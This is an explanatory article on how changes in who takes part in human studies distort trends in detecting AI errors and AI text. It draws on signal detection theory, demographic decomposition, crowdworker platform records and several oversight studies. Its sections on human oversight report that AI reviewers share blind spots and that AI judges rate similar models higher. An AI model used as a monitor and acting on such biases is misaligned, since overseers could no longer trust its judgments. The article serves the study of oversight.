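# Participant Pool Drift in Repeated Studies of Human Detection of AI Errors and AI Text

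## What is compared when human detection is measured year after year

Human detection studies measure how well people find errors in AI output, or how well they tell that output from human work. Most now concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write prose and code. Researchers show participants a mix of flawed and error-free items, or of machine-made and human-made ones, and count how often they correctly flag the flawed or machine-made items. Other people then compare scores from different years to see whether detection is getting harder.

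A human detection score depends on both the model and the people judging its output, and both change from one year to the next. The participant pool is everyone a study could recruit, given its platform, pay, screening and date. Participant pool drift is a change between studies in who takes part, what those people know, or what help they use. If the people who judged AI text in 2021 differ from those who judge it in 2026, the score may change because of them rather than the models.

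### How a detection study works

Researchers first need items whose status they already know. This is fairly easy with AI text, because they generate it themselves. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, took 30 nonfiction articles from American publications and had a language model write a counterpart to each from its title and subtitle. They shuffled the 60 articles and did not tell readers about the pairing. Readers labeled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that served as clues, and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

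Flawed test items take more work to prepare, because someone has to establish that each flaw exists. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), a study of code review at OpenAI, used two kinds of bug. Natural bugs were errors that ChatGPT had made unprompted and a human rater had already pointed out. Contractors planted the other bugs in model-written code and described each one as if they had caught it in review. Natural bugs tend to be easier to spot, because a person has already spotted them once. Planted bugs are harder to spot, but they are not errors that a model made itself. A research team that switched from one kind to the other would change the difficulty of its test even if the model stayed the same.

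Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, mixed the model's own errors with planted ones in a single programming session. Students described a program in plain English and a model wrote the code. If the code failed a set of hidden tests, the student received it unchanged. If it passed, the software asked the model to plant a bug and showed the student a version that ran but failed the tests. The platform also reported which tests had failed, so students were mostly repairing bugs that the tests had exposed, which is easier than noticing a bug without help.

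Some studies ask participants to judge an AI's answers or plans. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose two-choice questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually right, and they gave a probability for each answer before and after talking to it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an AI assistant drew up plans for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three plans were correct and three were imperfect. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome, and the researchers compared those replies with expert ratings of the plans.

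Studies also differ in what they count as catching an error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, point out that most experiments on human oversight check only whether the judge reached the right verdict, though a person can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Their datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, and mark the actual errors so that researchers can score separately whether a judge reached the right verdict and whether they identified the error. McAleese's team took a similar approach to open-ended code reviews, with raters judging whether a review included the specific known bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks.

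Telling AI text from human text is less closely related to flaw detection than it may seem. An AI-written article can be free of errors, and a reader can recognise its style without checking any facts. Results from this task are direct evidence of whether people know what machine prose looks like, but only indirect evidence of whether they would catch a wrong dosage or a security hole.

### The four measures

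The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of flawed or AI-made items that participants flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of error-free or human-made items that they flag. Two further measures come from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists first used to study perception.

The theory supposes that every item arouses some amount of suspicion in the person judging it. Flawed items arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap. The response criterion is the amount of suspicion a person needs before flagging an item. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average flawed item and the average sound one, in standard deviations:

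d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. The usual measure of the criterion is c, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. c is 0 for someone who leans neither way, negative for someone quick to flag, and positive for someone reluctant to flag.

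Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example with a detection rate of 93.32% and a false-alarm rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. If the same person becomes more cautious and c rises to +0.5, the detection rate drops to about 69% and the false-alarm rate to about 7%, while d' is still 2. Anyone who saw only the detection rates would conclude that this person had got much worse. Stanislaw and Todorov also note that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved. That finding has led to remedies that would not work if the cause were a loss of sensitivity.

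The percentage of correct answers, which many detection studies report, also mixes sensitivity with criterion. At a d' of 2, with equal numbers of each kind of item, it is 84% for a person with a neutral criterion and 81% for either version of the person above. The trust score in *Plan-Then-Execute* is a measure of this kind because it adds trust in good plans to distrust of bad ones.

d' has limits of its own. It is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a normal curve for both kinds of item, with the same spread. A plain yes-or-no task gives no way to test that assumption, though a task with graded ratings does. The formula also breaks down when someone makes no false alarms at all, because z(0) is minus infinity. One common correction, which appears in the methods of *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026),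 adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items, so that 0 false alarms in 30 becomes 0.5 in 31, or 1.6%. Participants in that study could also answer "not sure". Unless the analyst drops such answers first, they lower both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which makes them hard to compare with rates from a study that forced a choice.

### Why people line up the years

Part of the motive is practical, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and the ratings are useful only if the raters can tell good answers from bad. McAleese and colleagues expected that even seasoned experts would eventually be unable to judge models' output reliably. Research on "scalable oversight" looks for ways to help people supervise systems that outperform them, and Recchia and colleagues argue in *Confirmation bias* for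 testing whether such methods hold up as problems get harder and models get stronger. The *FindTheFlaws* datasets were also meant partly to track progress over time.

The question has become more pressing as AI has taken over more of the work. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They worry mainly about volume, and expect AI output to overwhelm human reviewers well before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding. This is a reason for caution in using detection rates to measure oversight, because a study in which participants spend most of an hour on one program shows what people can find, but little about what they do find when hundreds of changes are waiting.

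The other reason to compare scores across generations of models is to project when detection will fall to chance. The projection is meaningful only if each score measures the same thing. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) met this condition for GPT-2 and its successor GPT-3 in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They tested both models in one study, on one platform, with the same entry rules and 130 people for each combination of model and type of text.

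Comparisons across years rarely have that advantage. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 detection studies and compared them with earlier assessments to comment on whether human accuracy has changed. The judges in those studies included Mechanical Turk workers, spine surgeons, security professionals, two poetry critics and children aged six to ten. Later readers often cannot tell who the judges were. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) complain that human evaluations of generated text vary widely and are hard to replicate because they are poorly documented.

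### Where the participants come from

A crowdworker is someone paid to do tasks through an online platform. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific come up most in this literature. Other researchers hire freelancers on Upwork, recruit students from a university class, or pay specialists directly.

| Source | Example | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Clark and colleagues | People in the United States with over 1,000 completed tasks and an acceptance rate above 95% |
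| Prolific | Recchia and colleagues, *Confirmation bias* | People with an approval rate of at least 97% and a desktop or laptop computer |
| Upwork | Russell and colleagues | Self-described native English speakers, who also reported their education, profession and use of language models |
| University class | Pădurean and colleagues | Students in an introductory C programming course in Auckland, doing a graded assignment |
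| Hired specialists | McAleese and colleagues | Contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT, with a median of five years of Python by their own account |

An approval rate records how often earlier clients accepted a person's work. It doesn't measure whether that person can read code, so researchers who need a skill have to test for it. Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, looked for people who could program in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript. Of 680 responses, 55 met their criteria, and 10 people took part in the study. Researchers can also screen after the task, as Clark's team did when it discarded work whose explanations were vague, irrelevant or copied from the text.

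### Two designs

In a repeated cross-section, researchers run the same study several times and recruit new people each time. Clark and colleagues did this on a small scale when they reran their GPT-3 task with the same texts and entry rules but entirely different people. They had added a short training exercise, so the rerun tested the effect of training rather than change over time. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) is closer to a pure repeat, although its participants rated video quality rather than looking for AI errors. The researchers ran each test five times on Mechanical Turk and five times on Prolific, with a separate group every time and similar screening on both platforms.

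A fixed panel keeps the same people for every round. Russell and colleagues had five readers judge five batches of 60 articles. Half the articles were generated by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, with paraphrasing or other disguises in some batches. The readers never learned which articles they had misjudged, which limits how much they could learn from the task, but there could still be a practice effect, meaning a change in performance caused by having done the task before. Five people are also a small sample for claims about readers in general, and a panel loses members over several years.

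Neither design keeps everything constant. Russell's readers saw new articles in every batch, so the material changed along with the model. Some researchers add anchor items, which appear unchanged in every round, to help tell the two kinds of change apart.

### Four forms of drift

The simplest form of drift is turnover, which happens when people leave a platform and others join, or when researchers switch platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites several studies that found poor data quality on Mechanical Turk, which gives a careful team good reason to recruit on Prolific instead. A series of studies that moves from one platform to the other is then testing different people, even if no individual has changed.

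Participants' expertise can also change between studies. An early study may use crowdworkers and a later one surgeons or professional programmers, often because only specialists can judge the later models' work. This choice is sensible for each study, but it makes their scores hard to compare.

People who stay in the pool change as they become familiar with chatbots. Someone who had never knowingly read machine-written text in 2021 may read it every day in 2026 and recognize its common patterns. This familiarity could raise their sensitivity to AI text, but it could equally shift their criterion if they start to suspect everything they read. It also won't necessarily help them find bugs.

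Some participants also get help from language models. Xu and Malkin count a survey participant as a language model user if a model assisted with at least one written answer. They include people who only corrected their grammar, because researchers cannot distinguish them from people who had a model generate the whole answer. A detection study needs a broader definition, because a participant can paste the article or code into a chatbot, ask for a verdict and click the matching button, leaving no written answer to examine. The study then records the combined performance of a person and a model as human performance.

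All four forms of drift can affect a repeated cross-section. A fixed panel removes most of the turnover in participants, but its members still learn, change jobs and use chatbots between rounds.

### Other changes between rounds

Drift in the participant pool is separate from changes researchers make to the test, such as new items, reworded instructions, a redesigned interface or different pay. Even the instructions can affect results. Pădurean and colleagues warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, whereas participants in *Confirmation bias* were told that it was right most of the time. The warning gave the students more reason to be suspicious, so the two groups might well set different criteria for reporting an error even if they were equally able to detect one.

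Pay and screening are part of a study's design, but they also affect who takes part. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for the basic task and up to $2.25 for versions with longer training. The increase was fair given the extra reading, but higher pay can also attract people who would have skipped the lower-paid task. Two rounds of one study would also draw on different pools if they differed only in the approval threshold for entry. Clark's team required an acceptance rate above 95%, while Xu and Malkin, recruiting on the same platform in 2025, required an approval rate above 98%.

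## How a change in the people distorts the trend

### Splitting a change into two parts

The detection rate of a whole sample is an average over the groups of people in it. If w is the share of all judgments that a group supplied and r is that group's detection rate, the observed rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

with one term for each group. R can move between rounds because the group rates move or because the shares do. The composition effect is the part of the change that comes from the shares alone.

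In an invented example, novices catch 50% of model A's flaws and frequent AI users catch 85%. Model B's flaws are harder to catch, and the rates fall to 40% and 75%. Frequent users supply 20% of the judgments in the round with model A and 60% in the round with model B. The observed rate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 85 = 57% for model A and 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 75 = 61% for model B. The observed rate therefore rises by 4 points even though each group's rate falls by 10.

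Demographers have had a method for this problem since 1955, when the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*. Her method shows how much of a gap between two populations' death rates comes from their different mixes of age, sex and race. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, give her formula for the simplest case. Applied to detection rates, with averages taken over the two rounds, it is:

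- within-group part = sum over groups of (average share × change in rate)
- composition effect = sum over groups of (average rate × change in share)

Every group's rate fell by 10 points in the example, so the within-group part is −10. The novices' average rate is 45% and their share fell by 40 points, which contributes −18. The frequent users' average rate is 80% and their share rose by 40 points, which contributes +32. The composition effect is therefore +14, and adding the within-group part of −10 gives the observed +4.

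Such reversals happen in real data. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, report that the Dutch death rate rose from 8.63 to 8.70 per thousand people between 1991 and 1997, although death rates at given ages fell on average. The change in the population's age structure slightly outweighed the improvement.

Economists later developed a regression version. Oaxaca (1973) used it in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* to study the pay gap between men and women, and Alan Blinder published a very similar method the same year. Regression can handle characteristics that don't come in groups, such as weekly hours of chatbot use. Kitagawa's version needs only the shares and rates of each group, so a reader can apply it to two published studies without individual records, provided both broke down their results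 the same way.

When the groups change by different amounts, the split depends on which round's rates are used. Suppose the frequent users had fallen to 60% on model B instead of 75%. The composition effect would be +14 points with the first round's rates and +8 with the second's. Kitagawa's method, which averages the two, would give +11. She also offered a version with a third term for the interaction, and *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies that version to changes in jobs' exposure to AI.

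The choice of reference group can even change the sign of a difference's estimated contribution. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, compared deaths among men and women in intensive care, where one group of male patients had a death rate 3.5 points higher than the women's. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to the men's rate when women were the reference. They subtracted 0.7 points when men were the reference, though that figure was not statistically different from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, linear regression produced at least one reversal in 27, and a large pretrained model in 76. Most of the reversals were not statistically significant, but Quintero and colleagues show that more data would not remove the problem, and they advise reporting the results with each group as the reference.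 In detection studies, a reversal could occur if familiarity helped people with an older model but misled them about a newer one.

The method also works only on groups that the researchers recorded. If they asked about chatbot use but not profession, a shift from students to software engineers would be counted in the within-group part and look like a change in the models. The meaning of a label can also change. A self-described frequent user in 2023 may have asked a chatbot a few questions a week, while one in 2026 may supervise coding agents all day.

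### A change in readiness to flag

A group's detection rate can also rise because its members have become more suspicious. In a second invented example, everyone has a d' of 1 in both rounds, but their criterion c moves from 0.5 to 0, perhaps after a run of news stories about chatbots' mistakes. Under the usual normal-curve assumptions,

detection rate = Φ(d'/2 − c)
false-alarm rate = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

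where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The detection rate goes from 50% to 69% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 31%. A chart of detection rates would show a gain of 19 points, although d' has not changed. With equal numbers of each kind, the percentage of correct answers barely moves, from 67% to 69%.

The same shift can hide a real loss of sensitivity. If d' had dropped to 0.7 while the criterion moved to 0, the detection rate would still have risen to 64%.

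Reporting d' deals with most of this, but a mixed sample can distort d' too. Suppose everyone has a d' of 1, but half have a criterion of 0.5 and half have a criterion of −0.5. Their pooled detection rate is 67% and their pooled false-alarm rate is 33%, which gives a d' of only 0.88. A sample whose members vary more in how suspicious they are will therefore look less sensitive, unless the researchers calculate d' for each person before averaging.

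### Help from an assistant

Participants who secretly consult a language model add another group to the average, although one person can belong to it for some items and not for others. In a third invented example, unaided people catch 50% of flaws, an assistant catches 80%, and participants who consult the assistant copy its verdict. If u is the share of judgments made this way, then

R = (1 − u) × 50% + u × 80%

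As u rises from 10% to 40%, the observed rate goes from 53% to 62%. No one's own ability has changed.

Real participants don't always copy an AI assistant's answers, and the assistant isn't always more accurate than they are. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people on Prolific check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Unaided participants were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, however, its accuracy was 60.5% and that of the human verdicts was 71.3%. Participants who secretly used that fact-checker would probably score higher on the full set but could score lower on those 280 sentences. As participants improved with practice, the kinds of help that included the AI's own verdict began to make them less accurate.

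Researchers also cannot assume that participants will notice when the assistant fails. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were just as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four trials as by one that had been right. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes people missing errors when a language model's explanation came with a recommended decision. However, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that, in a test on hard items, seeing the AI's two leading answers raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong.

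The assistant's 80% in the invented example also depends on which model's flaws it is looking for. An assistant related to the tested model may have learned from much the same data, and so accept the same mistakes as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

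Using an assistant from a different company reduces this risk but does not remove it. Kim's team found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models grew more capable. They also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

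If the assistant in the example catches only 30% of the new model's flaws and makes 40% of the judgments, the observed rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 30% = 42%, down from 53%. An analyst who did not know about the assistant would conclude that people had found the new model's flaws harder to catch.

Experiments on code and documents suggest that this can happen, but they don't establish that similarity between related models is the cause. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The planted errors were also not ones that Claude tended to make, so they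 are a weak test of shared blind spots.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used mistakes that models themselves had made on 116 programming problems. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own code, the share of programs that passed their tests rose from 71.6% to 84.5%. Claude Opus 4.7's code passed 91.4% of the time before review. Claude's own review didn't improve that rate, and GPT-5.5's review lowered it to 82.8%. A model can evidently catch many of its own errors, and review by an unrelated model can make code worse. Unless researchers test the assistant on the study's own items, they can't tell whether its use has raised or lowered the score.

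### Why a larger sample doesn't help

Recruiting more people reduces random error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but it does not reduce the composition effect. With 100 independent judgments per round in the first example, the 4-point rise would have a standard error of about 7 points, and few researchers would treat it as evidence of a real change. With 10,000 per round, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the rise would look firmly established even though every group had become worse at the task.

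Shared assistants also make a sample smaller than it appears. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Forty participants who paste the same article into the same chatbot supply close to one independent judgment. Using different chatbots might not make their judgments much more independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

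### From a biased score to a biased trend

A change in the pool distorts the trend most when it keeps going in one direction. Vaupel and Canudas Romo show that an average's rate of change equals the average rate of change within the groups plus the covariance between the groups' levels and the growth rates of their shares. With two groups, the covariance is the gap between their levels multiplied by the yearly change in one group's share.

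Suppose the two rounds of the first example took place in 2024 and 2026. The gap between the groups is 35 points and the frequent users' share grows by 20 points a year, so the changing mix adds 7 points a year to the observed rate. Each group's own rate falls by 5 points a year, so the observed rate rises by 2 points a year. The table extends these invented figures to 2030, assuming both trends continue for as long as they can.

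| Year | Share of frequent users | Novices' rate | Frequent users' rate | Observed rate | Line fitted to 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20% | 50% | 85% | 57% | 57% |
| 2026 | 60% | 40% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 2028 | 100% | none left | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2030 | 100% | none left | 55% | 55% | 69% |

The line fits perfectly until 2028, when everyone in the sample is a frequent user and the mix can't change any further. After that, the observed rate drops by 5 points a year and the projection fails, which no one could have predicted from the earlier totals. If the mix had instead stopped changing in 2026, the observed rate in 2030 would have been 41%, and the projection would have been 28 points too high, or four years of the 7-point bias.

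Not all drift has this effect. If the mix of participants moves back and forth from round to round, it mostly scatters the points around the line. A single switch of platform falls between these two cases. Suppose people's ability stays constant over five annual rounds, but the researchers use a new platform for the last two, and its participants score 10 points higher. A straight line fitted to the five scores rises by 3 points a year, and anyone who extends it will predict further rises of 3 points a year, even though the change happened only once.

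### Three things that advance together

Suppose researchers test the newest model each year on the same panel, whose members keep using chatbots. A regression then cannot separate the effects of model generation, participants' accumulated experience and calendar date, which covers whatever else changes from year to year, such as press coverage of AI. All three advance by one step a year, so the regression can estimate only the sum of their slopes. A rise of 2 points a year could combine a loss of 5 from harder models with a gain of 7 from experience, or a loss of 1 with a gain of 3, or it could come entirely from the date.

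Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem. They want to separate the effects of a person's age, the year of measurement (the period) and the year of birth (the cohort), but year of birth is always the year of measurement minus age. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows algebraically that an analyst can add any number to the slopes for age and cohort, subtract the same number from the slope for period, and get exactly the same predictions. *A stratified age-period-cohort model for spatial heterogeneity in all-cause mortality* (2018) concludes that there is "no genuine solution", although many researchers add assumptions based on expert knowledge or mathematical convenience. Their results then depend on which assumptions they add.

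*Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) explains that analysts can estimate departures from a straight line without extra assumptions. A sudden drop in detection in the year of one particular model is therefore more informative than a steady decline. But it doesn't identify the model as the cause if something else happened that year and affected everyone.

Recruiting people with different amounts of experience in every round solves only part of the problem. Experience no longer tracks the date, but the year someone started using chatbots still equals the date minus their years of use. Demographers have the same problem with age, date and birth year. People who started in 2022 may well have been more curious or more technical than those who started in 2026. Testing old and new models on the same day, as Clark and colleagues did with GPT-2 and GPT-3, does separate model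 generation from date.

A deeper objection is that age, period and cohort effects may depend on one another. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) rejects the assumption that they are independent and treats a cohort effect as an interaction between age and period. Experience with chatbots could work similarly. Someone who has learned the verbal habits of one generation of models may spot its text easily but have little advantage when the next generation writes differently. An analyst would then have no single effect of experience to subtract.

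### Two questions about detection

Whether growing familiarity counts as a bias depends on what the researchers want to know. It is a confound if they are asking how hard a new model's flaws are to detect for a fixed kind of person, such as a programmer with five years of Python and one year of using chatbots. If they are asking how well the people available today do against today's models, familiarity is part of the answer. In the first invented example, it is correct both that detection fell by 10 points for a fixed kind of person and that it rose by 4 points for the people available.

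A company deciding how far to rely on its code reviewers needs results for those reviewers, and it can't learn much about them from the growing share of frequent AI users on Prolific. If the reviewers normally work with an assistant, the company needs their score with that assistant. A sample in which some crowdworkers secretly used various chatbots is a poor substitute. The company also needs the false-alarm rate, since someone has to look into every false alarm.

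To find out whether models are improving faster than people's ability to judge their output, researchers need to compare results from the same kind of person over time, which gets harder each year. In 2021, it was ordinary for an adult never to have used a chatbot. By 2026, such adults are less common and probably differ from other people in age, work or attitude to technology. A study that recruited only people without chatbot experience in both years would hold familiarity constant, but its two samples would probably differ in those other ways.

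## Who took part: platform records and the samples of published studies

Mechanical Turk opened in 2005, and Amazon stopped accepting completed tasks there on September 30, 2026. Researchers surveyed its workers many times in between, so there is a long record of how its participant pool changed. Since the platform closed, nobody can repeat a study like Clark's with workers recruited there.

### Turnover on Mechanical Turk

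Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, ran a short survey on Mechanical Turk from March 2015 to July 2017. They posted a new copy every 15 minutes and paid 5 cents for about 30 seconds' work. Each worker could answer at most once every 30 days. They collected 84,511 responses from 39,461 people.

To estimate how fast workers left, they used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose n₁ workers answer in one month, n₂ answer in a later month, and m answer in both. If nobody leaves and everyone is equally likely to answer, the population is about

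N = n₁n₂ / m

In April 2015, 2,812 workers answered. June brought 2,828 responses, 593 of them from people who had also answered in April. The formula gives an estimate of about 13,400 workers. When Difallah and his co-authors compared months that were further apart, the overlap shrank and the estimate grew, as expected if workers were leaving. Assuming a constant departure rate, they estimated that half the workers would leave within 404 days.

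At that rate, about 29% of the workers would still be there after two years and about 4% after five. A team that reran a detection study after five years would be testing almost entirely new people. In the model, every worker is equally likely to leave, but a core of regulars may well have stayed much longer. Difallah and colleagues summarize the half-life as 12 to 18 months.

They also found that new arrivals roughly balanced departures, so the platform stayed about the same size while its members changed. Their best estimates were more than 100,000 available workers, with about 2,000 active at any moment. The simple formula had given a much lower figure because a few people answered very often and most answered rarely.

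Turnover sometimes also changed the mix of workers. Around May 2016, the American share dropped sharply and the Canadian and British shares rose. Difallah's team believe Amazon had relaxed a 2012 restriction on enrolling workers from abroad. The international share then drifted back towards its earlier level. An earlier paper, *Who Are the Crowdworkers?*, described a longer shift from a mainly American workforce on moderate incomes to a more international one with many young, well-educated Indian workers.

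The mix even varied within a day. In Difallah's survey, Americans made up about 45% of respondents at 10:00 UTC and about 90% at midnight. *Intertemporal Differences Among MTurk Workers* reports small but important demographic differences by time of day, and between people who joined a study early and those who joined late. The day of the week made little difference. A rule that admits only Americans, like the one Clark's team used, removes most of the variation in nationality but not the difference between early and late arrivals. Two studies with the same entry rules could therefore draw somewhat different samples just because one filled in an afternoon and the other took a week.

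### New workers and familiar participants

High turnover on Mechanical Turk did not necessarily bring new people into research samples. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of TurkPrime, a company that helped researchers run studies on the platform. From 2016 to 2018, between 80,000 and 85,000 American workers a year took at least one task through TurkPrime. More than half of each year's workers were new to TurkPrime's records, though some may have worked elsewhere on Mechanical Turk before. The company had an interest in showing that researchers had not exhausted the pool.

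Workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks made up 72.4% of all workers but did only 12.3% of the tasks. The most active 5.7% of workers did 42.2% of the tasks.

Entry rules partly determine which of these people a researcher gets. Researchers usually required a 95% approval rating and at least 100 completed tasks, and Robinson and colleagues calculate that the task minimum alone excluded close to 35% of workers. Clark's team required more than 1,000 completed tasks. If the TurkPrime figures still held in 2021, that rule excluded nearly three-quarters of the platform's workers and left the group that completed most of the tasks.

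Strict rules of this kind can turn a repeated cross-section into an accidental panel, because researchers who recruit afresh each time may still get some of the same regulars, who by then have had more practice. If the researchers later relax the rules, they bring in people with much less research experience. Either change could affect the score, and a table of participants' ages and countries would show neither.

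*Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues, 2015) reports on participants in a large replication project who completed 12 experimental tasks, then repeated them a few days, a week or a month later. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*, the average effect of the experimental manipulations fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations. It fell most among people whom the researchers had moved to a different version of a task. The researchers had no direct evidence of the cause.

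Those figures measure how far a manipulation changed people's answers, not how well they performed, so we can't tell from them whether repetition would raise or lower a detection score. Detection is closer to a test of skill, which practice may well improve. Robinson's team cite findings that experienced Mechanical Turk workers scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, than less experienced people on other platforms. Many workers had seen the puzzles before.

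Tasks that ask people to tell AI content from human content may now be heading the same way. Ramos counted at least 16 such studies published in the first three months of 2026. In *How do different research panels compare for participants in 2026?*, the market research company Conjointly found that Prolific respondents reported completing a median of 90 surveys a month. Some probably counted surveys that had screened them out. Even so, someone who takes part that often could easily have judged AI text for several research teams, and a question about chatbot use would not reveal that.

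### Falling data quality

*An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared four waves of data from around the summer of 2018, when researchers began to raise concerns, and found that the quality of workers' answers had also fallen. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) traced part of the problem to people who used virtual private servers to get into studies they were not eligible for. Data from 38 studies showed that this fraud had existed for some time and had recently increased. The fraudulent respondents gave particularly poor answers, which could make experimental effects look weaker.

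By 2024 the gap between platforms was very large. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Anyone who reads both should agree with one and disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. Most pairs were negatively correlated among 100 people on Prolific and 100 on Connect, another recruitment platform. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of the pairs were positively correlated, because so many people gave much the same answer to everything.

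The usual filters for experience and approval rate did not help, and common attention checks didn't solve the problem either. Kay recruited 400 workers without a filter and another 600 who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%. In the unfiltered group, 48% of workers had positively correlated answers, as did 43% of the filtered group, compared with 1% of participants on Connect and none on Prolific.

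*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* suggests that accounts that produce poor data can keep high approval rates because universities generally expect researchers to pay everyone who finishes a study, whatever the quality of their answers.

Some estimates of how many Mechanical Turk respondents are careless are probably too high. Kay cites a range of 74% to 97%, with the top figure coming from a study by Webb and Tangney. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik objects that Webb and Tangney used raw data without basic quality checks, and the article adds that they counted people who never finished. Kay's results are harder to dismiss on those grounds because they held up after screening.

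Careless answers pull accuracy in a detection study towards chance. Suppose half the items are AI-made and attentive participants are right 70% of the time. Participants who click at random, or always give the same answer, are right 50% of the time. If they make up 45% of the sample, roughly the level in Kay's Mechanical Turk groups, observed accuracy is 0.55 × 70 + 0.45 × 50 = 61%, compared with 70% without them. A team that moved from Mechanical Turk to Prolific in 2024 might therefore have seen accuracy rise by 9 points with no change in the models or in anyone's ability. If it had stayed on Mechanical Turk while response quality fell, it might have seen a decline and blamed better models.

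This also makes results near chance hard to interpret. Ramos's review includes a 2025 study in which 600 Mechanical Turk workers could not tell AI text from human text. If those workers resembled the ones Kay tested, much of the result could come from people who weren't reading the texts.

*Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, which surveyed psychology papers published in 2024, found that researchers still used the platform widely.

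### The platforms that remain

Recent comparisons agree that data quality on Mechanical Turk had become unusually poor. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. An automated check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk as software agents, and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of traditional bots than those of language models. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) compared online participants with AI agents and with people in a laboratory, and also found high quality on some platforms but not others.

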